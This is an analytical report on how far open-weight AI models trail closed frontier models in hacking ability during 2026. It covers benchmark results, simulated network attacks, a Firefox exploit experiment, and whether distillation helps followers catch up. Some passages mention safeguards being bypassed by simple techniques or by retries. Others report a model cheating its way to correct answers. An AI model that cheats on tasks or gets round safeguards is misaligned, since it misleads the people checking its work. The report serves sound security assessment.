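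The choice of starting point could add months to Amazon Ergo's lag. Ergo matched Fable 5 when its weights came out on 1 December, which gives the lag of 175 days. If Mythos Preview would already have scored as high as Ergo, the lag would be 238 days, counted from the April announcement. If the early version was just as good, the lag would be 280 days, counted from first internal use. No published score on this index shows whether either condition holds.

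Fable 5's release date is a doubtful starting point for measuring the lag in hacking, because Anthropic says the model's safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity work. The release on 9 June gave the public Mythos-class coding ability, but only trusted partners could use the hacking ability freely.

### What unreleased models hide

The lag is measured from a closed model's release, so it leaves out any time the developer had the ability before then. If the developer had it h days before release, the full time between the ability first existing and being published as open weights is the measured lag plus h. Raschka and Epoch AI both mention this problem, and Epoch AI adds that leading developers sometimes don't release their most capable models at all, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

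The size of h is mostly unknown. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 in-house for six weeks before releasing it, as it had the early Mythos Preview, then Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release would be 106 days instead of 64. Followers also finish models before they publish them, so the two delays partly cancel out in a comparison of what two developers have in-house. But an attacker who needs downloadable weights can't use a follower's unreleased model, so only the closed developer's delay has to be added when measuring how far such attackers lag behind the frontier.

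Followers have also yet to match the newest closed models, so the lags for those models cannot be fully measured. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 24 days old on 3 December, so the lag for its level was known only to be longer than 24 days. Published averages cover only the levels followers have already reached, and followers could take more or less time to reach today's frontier.

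It would probably be longer if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower whose speed has two parts: its own progress, a, and what it gains from the leader through diffusion, δG, where G is the score gap and δ is the rate at which the follower benefits from it. While the follower keeps pace with the leader, its lag is G/(a + δG). If the leader halts, the gap starts to close, and diffusion fades because there is less left to learn from the leader. The time the follower needs to catch up is then longer than the lag by a factor of

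(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u = δG/a, calculated at the moment of the halt. It is the ratio of what the follower gains through diffusion to what it achieves by itself.

The paper takes its figures for the lag (4 to 8 months) and the catch-up time (about 12 months) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a lag of six months, the factor is 2 and u is about 3.9, so diffusion would supply roughly 80% of the follower's speed. Once the follower had closed half the gap, diffusion would supply half as much, and the follower's total speed would fall by 40%. The 80% is no more reliable than the 12-month figure, which is assumed rather than measured. But the more a follower depends on the leader's work, the more a measured lag understates the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped advancing.

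## How far downloadable models trail in hacking ability

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't filter their requests or cut them off, so the lag of open-weight models matters more in hacking than in most other fields. In 2026 tests, the best open-weight model ranged from level with the best closed models to about seven months behind them. Much of that spread comes from whether a test requires a working exploit or only triggering the flaw.

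### The first public estimates

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of this gap in July 2026. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and V4-Pro, released in spring by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on the 70 of its 96 narrow tasks that allow comparison with older models. Eighteen of the 70 need only a general technical background, and eight are at expert level. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

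GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best hacking models released four months before it. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, so the low token cap doesn't explain the result.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the hacking frontier even when new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months really describes GLM-5.2.

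AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is just bad at sticking to a long plan.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag had therefore shortened by the summer of 2026, at least for the best open-weight model.

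In a separate test, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 131 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, so faulty hosting by an outside company can't explain the lag.

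An earlier CAISI evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the previous generation, trailed GPT-5 on two hacking benchmarks. It scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and 50.5% to GPT-5's 65.6% on CVE-Bench. Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but lost to it on Cybench.

The open-weight models in AISI's July comparison were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, using all 100 million tokens in one attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28.

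For the price of one Opus attempt on a range, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but not if it stalls at the same step every time.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to find the prompts and tools that suited them best. Safeguards hardly affected the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, but AISI overcame this by retrying a few times. AISI also cautioned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before that jump.

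### Kimi K3 and ExploitBench

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the next candidate. The British and American institutes tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs programs on web pages in Google's Chrome. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per vulnerability, ordered by severity. The first flags are for reaching the flawed code and making it crash. Later ones are for reading and writing memory at will and for taking control of what the program does next. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code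 execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target. The score is the percentage of all flags earned.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of cyberattack ability and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. All of Kimi K3's points came from intermediate steps, which are of limited use to an attacker who can't complete the exploit.

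Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already finished it, the two most reliable in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

The score gaps are large, but Kimi K3's lag is no longer than GLM-5.2's was. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April, so the frontier passed Kimi K3's level between those months. The lag on this range, measured to the release of Kimi K3's weights, was therefore between 3.6 and 5.7 months. The gap in steps was wide because closed models had improved greatly since April. On ExploitBench the lag was at least 3.6 months, because Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in CAISI's earlier test.

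UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the US models' filters to measure full ability. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3 because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

### GLM-5.3 and the easier benchmark

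Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. By Z.ai's own figures, the model beat the best US models on one hacking benchmark and was far behind them on two others. The scores below come from Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 of 869 | 39 of 869 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 of 869 | 70 of 869 |
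| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 of 869 | 247 of 869 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 of 869 | 293 of 869 |

Z.ai labels the Anthropic model Fable 5, which is doubtful because Fable 5's safeguards pass hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 scored only 38.1% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the 83.8% and 78.0% scores to Mythos 5, which fits them better because it is the same model without the hacking safeguards.

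CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 known bugs in 188 software projects. The model has to write an input that triggers the bug and causes a crash that a checking tool can detect. The technology company noze points out in its post *GLM-5.3* that this is a different task from finding a new vulnerability. The benchmark has four levels, which give the model different amounts of information about the bug. An older model, GPT-4.1, succeeded on 3.45% of tasks at the level with the least information and 17.12% at the level with the most, so scores from different levels aren't comparable. Four days after GLM-5.3 launched, its score was still missing from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

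CyberGym understates how far followers trail, for several reasons. The most important is that strong models now get nearly the same score on it. GLM-5.2 trails the best model in the table by about 7 points on CyberGym but by more than 50 on ExploitBench. A follower can catch up on CyberGym while the leaders move ahead on harder tasks that it doesn't contain.

Triggering a flaw is also the stage where weaker models come closest to stronger ones, as Anthropic found when it compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview on patched flaws. The same pattern had appeared with GLM-5.2. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at security investigations and finding vulnerabilities. Two weeks later, CAISI published the model's ExploitBench score of 21.4%, well under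 half of Mythos Preview's.

Training may also have helped. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CyberGym's bugs became public between 2017 and April 2025, so recent models' training data may include some of them.

A high CyberGym score is weak evidence of how many new flaws a model would find. When the benchmark's creators let models search freely, they got 759 crashes, and manual checking confirmed nine zero-days among them, or about one for every 84 crashes. Z.ai also points to a public register that listed 2,436 findings in August. But one security firm, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56% of those, and university laboratories hundreds more. noze's *GLM-5.3* concludes that the register reflects a disclosure programme rather than the ability of one model.

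### How good GLM-5.3 is at building exploits

ExploitGym has 869 tasks, each with a flaw in an ordinary program, V8 or the Linux kernel, and measures how many a model solves by exploiting that flaw. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 15% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34%.

GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 on this benchmark comes partly from its speed. Z.ai set the limits in hours and assumed that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 produces 40. GLM-5.3 can therefore write about 830,000 tokens in two hours, while Kimi K3 needs nearly six hours to write as many. It is best to compare GLM-5.3's two-hour result with Kimi K3's six-hour result, which narrows the lead from 105 solved tasks against 36 to 105 against 70. The difference in speed would matter to an attacker in a hurry, but not to one willing to leave a model running overnight.

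ExploitBench has a different weakness, which is that it also counts flags captured through bugs other than the one the task was about. Depending on the model, only 36.4% to 83.1% of captured flags came from the intended bug. The score is thus a better measure of whether a model can break V8 somehow, which is enough for most attackers, than of whether it can exploit a particular flaw.

GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, far below the best score in August but close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two scores are comparable, GLM-5.3 was a little under five months behind on this benchmark. Differences in testing method may account for a few points, since Z.ai reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and CAISI's first test measured 21.4%.

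*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports from Anthropic's own tests that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises the result as near parity. Anthropic also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

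Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting its rival's open weights as dangerous. But others also found GLM-5.3 much stronger than earlier open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues quote a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranks it first among open-weight models for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with the rise in Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures.

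The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec (2026) says in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it got some correct answers by cheating. This is a reason for caution about benchmark scores in general, although Z.ai restricted internet access in its hacking tests to make cheating harder.

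### Epoch AI's index and six Firefox releases

In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag using an index that combines hacking benchmarks. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the score of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated a four-month lag in general ability. One would expect a longer lag in hacking, since the index consists mostly of exploit-building tests.

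Here too, it matters which date we count back from. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch gives January or February, around the release of Opus 4.6. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, gives March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. The second reading is closer to how Epoch AI measured the lag in general ability, and it fits better with Anthropic's exploit tests, in which GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview.

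Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on a real browser, using the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources who exploits the patch gap. For each version, GLM-5.3 could use only what was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published in the source code but not yet shipped.

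GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. It built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could use the same method to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

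In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and worked out how to read and change memory inside Firefox, but the browser's other protections still blocked access to the file. It then added more stages to the attack, diagnosing crashes and abandoning approaches that failed, until opening the page was enough to give it access.

The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second vulnerability, which was not public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the same attack should now be harder. Because of this dependence, an attacker could not reach a user's files using a published fix alone, and defenders can break several attacks at once by fixing one vulnerability they share.

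The experiment went further than Anthropic's Firefox tests of Mythos Preview in that GLM-5.3's attacks worked against the browser people actually use, not just the JavaScript engine. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model, because it had far more time and computing power for each target.

The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent a total of more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker's first attack would therefore cost much more than later ones, although a criminal group could spread that cost over many victims. The researchers presented the work to the model as a security exercise, and none of the providers they used, including Z.ai, blocked it.

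They spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, all of which failed. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Chrome and Firefox now release updates every week, but an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit could still have several days to use it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

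The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). AISI tested Moonshot's newest open-weight model and Anthropic's restricted June model on three ranges with better security than its early ones. According to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), both models had the same hacking tools, no internet access, and up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice what AISI had allowed on its older ranges.

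Doing Life is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, the weaker ways of logging in are disabled, and the machines sign their network traffic to make tampering harder. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no password, and its only target is a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind the website have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in.

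| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10; step 19 of 23 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | None; step 21 of 23 in the best attempt |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 | None of 12 |

A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be due to chance, so these results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. The averages are more informative, and they were also close on both Doing Life ranges. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences in either direction with so few attempts.

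Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its service 136 days (4.5 months) after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and released the weights 12 days later, at 4.9 months. Both lags fall within AISI's July range of 4 to 7 months. If Mythos Preview would already have done equally well in April, the lag to the weights would be 6.9 months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or bypass any safeguards. Mythos 5 was tested with its safeguards disabled, so its results represent a version that few people can use. The match is notable because Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it.

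Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). An attacker would also pay for failed attempts. If those cost about the same, three successes in ten attempts would cost about $140 each, which is still very little for control of a company's network.

Neither model finished Zero Energy, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had finished it in every completed run. Chance can't explain the difference, because twelve failures in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at most about 26%, far below that of either Astra model. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, so closed models were already well ahead of Mythos 5 by the time an open-weight model matched it. It is still unknown how long open-weight models will take to finish Zero Energy.

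The Doing Life ranges are harder than The Last Ones, but their attack paths are also planted. None of the three has active defenders, a penalty for setting off alarms, or cloud services, which many companies rely on. AISI did not test exploit development this time, so it is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos 5 in the skill where open-weight models have usually been weakest, though Ament and colleagues thought early benchmark data suggested that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3.

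### What a shorter lag means for the difference in ability

Open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, and AISI thinks the lag has broadly held since. The shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean the gap in ability has narrowed, because the frontier may also have sped up.

Suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months and is H at the start. After t months it is H × 2^(t/d). A follower with a lag of L months is where the frontier was L months earlier, so its horizon is H × 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing the first by the second gives

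frontier's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(L/d)

The ratio depends only on how many doublings fit into the lag. If the lag and the doubling time both halve, the follower is just as far behind in ability as before.

The table applies the formula to AISI's two doubling times for hacking.

| Period | Lag | Doubling time | Frontier's horizon divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with AISI's estimate at the time | 6 to 10 months | 8 months | 1.7 to 2.4 |
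| 2025, with AISI's later estimate | 6 to 10 months | 4.7 months | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 4.7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 |

Based on the estimates AISI had at each time, the difference in ability between open-weight and frontier models grew slightly while the time lag shrank. In mid-2026, if the best open-weight model could handle hacking tasks that take an expert an hour, frontier models could handle tasks that take an expert roughly two to three hours.

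The second row shows that the difference may not have grown. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months covers the whole period since late 2024, including 2025. If the frontier was already doubling that fast in 2025, open-weight models were 2.4 to 4.4 times behind then and have since come closer in ability as well as in time. A shorter lag is compatible with an equal or larger difference, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the difference grew or shrank.

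The formula also assumes that the frontier improves smoothly, and that the lag in AISI's success rates equals the lag in time horizons at the same success rate and token budget. The jump in April violated the first assumption. GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.6, which predates the jump, but Mythos Preview was already far above the 4.7-month trend, so the true ratio in mid-2026 was probably higher than 2.8.

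The main unknown for December is how quickly the frontier's horizon doubles. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 4.5 months, that horizon would be 2.2 times as long as the downloadable model's if it doubles every four months, and 4.8 times as long if it doubles every two. Faster doubling would give defenders who use the best closed models a much larger advantage over attackers who rely on downloaded ones.

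## How other developers catch up, and what holds them back

A developer several months behind the frontier can get closer by training on more code, extending the last stage of training, copying a stronger model's answers, or learning from rivals' papers and former staff. Each method has different obstacles. For instance, filters on Claude's answers make Claude harder to copy but don't affect a developer that writes its own training tasks.

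### Hacking skill from coding data

An AI developer can, without setting out to, build a model that is able to hack. Attackers need to work out why a program crashes and write code under awkward constraints, and both are ordinary programming skills. A company that wants to sell a coding assistant therefore collects much of the training data that hacking requires.

In April the main evidence for this was Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Mythos Preview to hack. In October Moonshot added evidence from an experiment. It had noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at exploiting flaws as post-training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another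 model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Moonshot removed the security data from both training stages, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained on all the data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections against exploits switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the target run code chosen by the model. Within three attempts, the model trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the one trained without security data solved 81.0%.

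Without the security data, the model thus still succeeded about nine-tenths as often, which is the best public evidence that hacking skill comes with coding skill. But Moonshot changed only the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever its base had already learned about security. The benchmark is also Moonshot's own, and outsiders can't check it. The security data did matter, since the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19% without it.

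Kimi K3, the previous model, was less able to carry its coding skill over to exploits. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, judged its coding comparable to that of the leading American models. Yet it completed no exploits to the most severe level in the British and American tests in July.

GLM-5.3 is a different case, because Z.ai deliberately rewarded it for finding security flaws, a skill useful to defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model then became better at building exploits than Z.ai had intended.

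### More post-training on the same base

Training a new base model requires a long, expensive run over an enormous amount of text. A developer trying to catch up can avoid this by improving a base model it already has. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2. "Scaling post-training is all we did", the company wrote, as quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on GLM-5.2 for two months' work. It scored 7 points higher on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where it tied with Kimi K3, a model with almost four times as many parameters. It also more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench.

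Z.ai needed computing power and many tasks for the model to practise on. Each task comes in an environment, a simulated workspace with the files and tools for the job. In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning training system had slowed down, fix the slowdown, and prove that the fix had not made the results worse. Z.ai's developers could not build enough environments themselves, so they had AI agents build more.

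The agents also built some of the graders that scored the attempts. A bad grader can teach the model to cheat, because the model learns whatever earns a high score. Z.ai had each grader built without access to the task's reference solution, and used its scores only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished or untouched one. These checks evidently did not remove every incentive to cheat, since outside testers later caught GLM-5.3 cheating.

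Followers can also buy training environments. Many sources have told Interconnects that American data companies sell them to Chinese developers, possibly including the same environments that leading American developers use. Interconnects describes the size of this trade as very uncertain. If it is large, followers save the time it would take to work out what to train on.

More post-training seems to help least with broad knowledge. GLM-5.3 correctly answered 42.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, and scored lower than some older Claude and Grok models. A larger base model can store more facts, which may be one reason Z.ai plans a model with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is also limited to text.

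This weakness matters less for hacking, because a model can look up details in the code it is attacking, and exploits make good practice tasks since a program can check whether they work. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier reports that Moonshot gave the model much more of it, in hundreds of subject areas at once, on what appears to be the same base as Kimi K3.

### Copying a stronger model

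Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's answers are most useful when they include the reasoning that led to them. Developers usually hide that reasoning, but Interconnects mentions a recent paper that found simple ways to extract it. The follower can also ask the stronger model to judge the weaker model's answers, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation.

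The follower needs access to the stronger model, which that model's developer may try to deny. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, published a memorandum accusing entities based in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to Fudan University, the memorandum described the use of proxy accounts and techniques to avoid detection, and called for companies and the government to share more information about them.

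Distillation saves a follower from having to work out what a good answer looks like. But as Interconnects points out, a follower can't distil the environments for reinforcement learning, the systems for running them at scale, or the methods for combining them. Distillation also can't teach a skill that the stronger model refuses to show.

Estimates of distillation's importance differ. Interconnects does not consider it the major factor in Chinese developers' progress. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has several times traced distillation attempts to Chinese developers, but that outsiders do not know how much these attempts helped. scaling01 also looked for an unnatural acceleration in progress that might show when distillation began to have an effect. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite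 having less computing power. But this acceleration is weak evidence of distillation, because catching up may be easier than leading and developers can train for the well-known tests in the index.

The most concrete evidence is that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its larger model, GLM-5.5, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, distillation was helping Z.ai enough that restricting it contributed to the delay. But this explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

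Distillation from Claude probably mattered less in hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model, so Z.ai had little opportunity to copy Mythos-class exploits from Claude. Yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Z.ai may have learned from OpenAI's models or bypassed a developer's safeguards, but a simpler explanation is that GLM-5.3 learned these skills from Z.ai's own training tasks.

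### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of using Fable 5 to train it. In a post on X, he described "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", which he distinguished from legitimate uses of distillation, such as making smaller and cheaper models, as Quartz (2026) reports. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government could sanction foreign developers whose models were found to depend on stolen technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration's new position, which supports open-weight models in general while accusing Chinese companies of theft.

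Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to develop Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Researchers disagreed about whether the dates allowed it. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The same article reports objections from AI experts that a model's outputs are not under copyright.

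Xian left out that Fable 5 was also on sale from 9 to 12 June, so Moonshot could have used it for about 18 days in all before announcing Kimi K3. That is far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but a developer can add distilled answers near the end of post-training. It is therefore unlikely that most of Kimi K3's ability came from Fable 5. Fable 5 could still have contributed late in training, and earlier Claude models could have contributed more because they had been available for longer.

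China's government also rejected the accusation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said there was no actual evidence for it and pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. The spokesperson added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, which may be true but does not address what Moonshot did.

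### Whether filters held back Kimi K3

Kimi K3's results in July suggested an indirect way to test the accusation. The model was close to the frontier in general ability and coding but weak at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers, which would explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain plenty of good code but few exploits.

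As support, The Decoder notes that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which revealed abilities that ordinary customers could hardly reach. But this only shows which abilities Moonshot could not have copied. The same gap would have appeared if Moonshot had copied nothing and had done little training on exploits.

GLM-5.2 makes that second explanation more plausible. Z.ai launched it four days after Fable 5 first went on sale, too soon for Z.ai to have learned much from that model, and its exploit score was even lower than Kimi K3's. GLM-5.3 then improved greatly through extra post-training.

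Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of whether Moonshot could gain hacking skill only by copying Claude. It matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, even though Anthropic's filters were still in place and Moonshot had removed security data from the model's training. Filtered answers may still explain part of Kimi K3's weakness, but they did not permanently limit what Moonshot could achieve.

The comparison is incomplete because AISI tested attacks on networks, while the weakness in July was in building exploits for a browser engine. Moonshot's own test covers exploit-building, but there is no published Kimi K3 score to compare with the 81.0%. If the filters delayed Moonshot, the delay was probably no more than the roughly three months between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and post-training would have taken some of that time anyway.

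### Published methods, staff and falling costs

Once a new kind of model is on sale, other developers know that the approach works and can concentrate on reproducing it, even without the model's outputs. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading developer jumps ahead, and others then identify the main advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, is an example. Before releasing it in September 2024, OpenAI had published research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and hired Noam Brown, known for his work on game-playing AI. Cloutier and colleagues say that both were clues to what the company was doing, and that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 only 130 days after o1-preview.

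By their count, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1. In the next cycle, which began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, catching up took 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle. But if the latest cycle began with GPT-5.2 instead, catching up took 6 months, a decline of less than a third. Three cycles are too few to establish a regular halving, but they suggest that copying a new approach has become faster.

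Staff who change employers can bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. The French developer Mistral, for example, grew out of a wave of departures from Meta's AI laboratory, and its Mixtral model of December 2023 narrowed the gap between open-weight models and GPT-4. Interconnects attributes part of Z.ai's success to its close ties with Tsinghua University, which supplies it with skilled computer scientists. No source here estimates how many months either advantage saves, so it is hard to say how much a ban on hiring or publishing would lengthen the lag.

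Better methods also let developers reach a given level with fewer resources. Moonshot said that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor because of better data, better training methods, and design changes that it had published shortly before. Other developers can now use those design changes, so followers contribute methods as well as adopt them.

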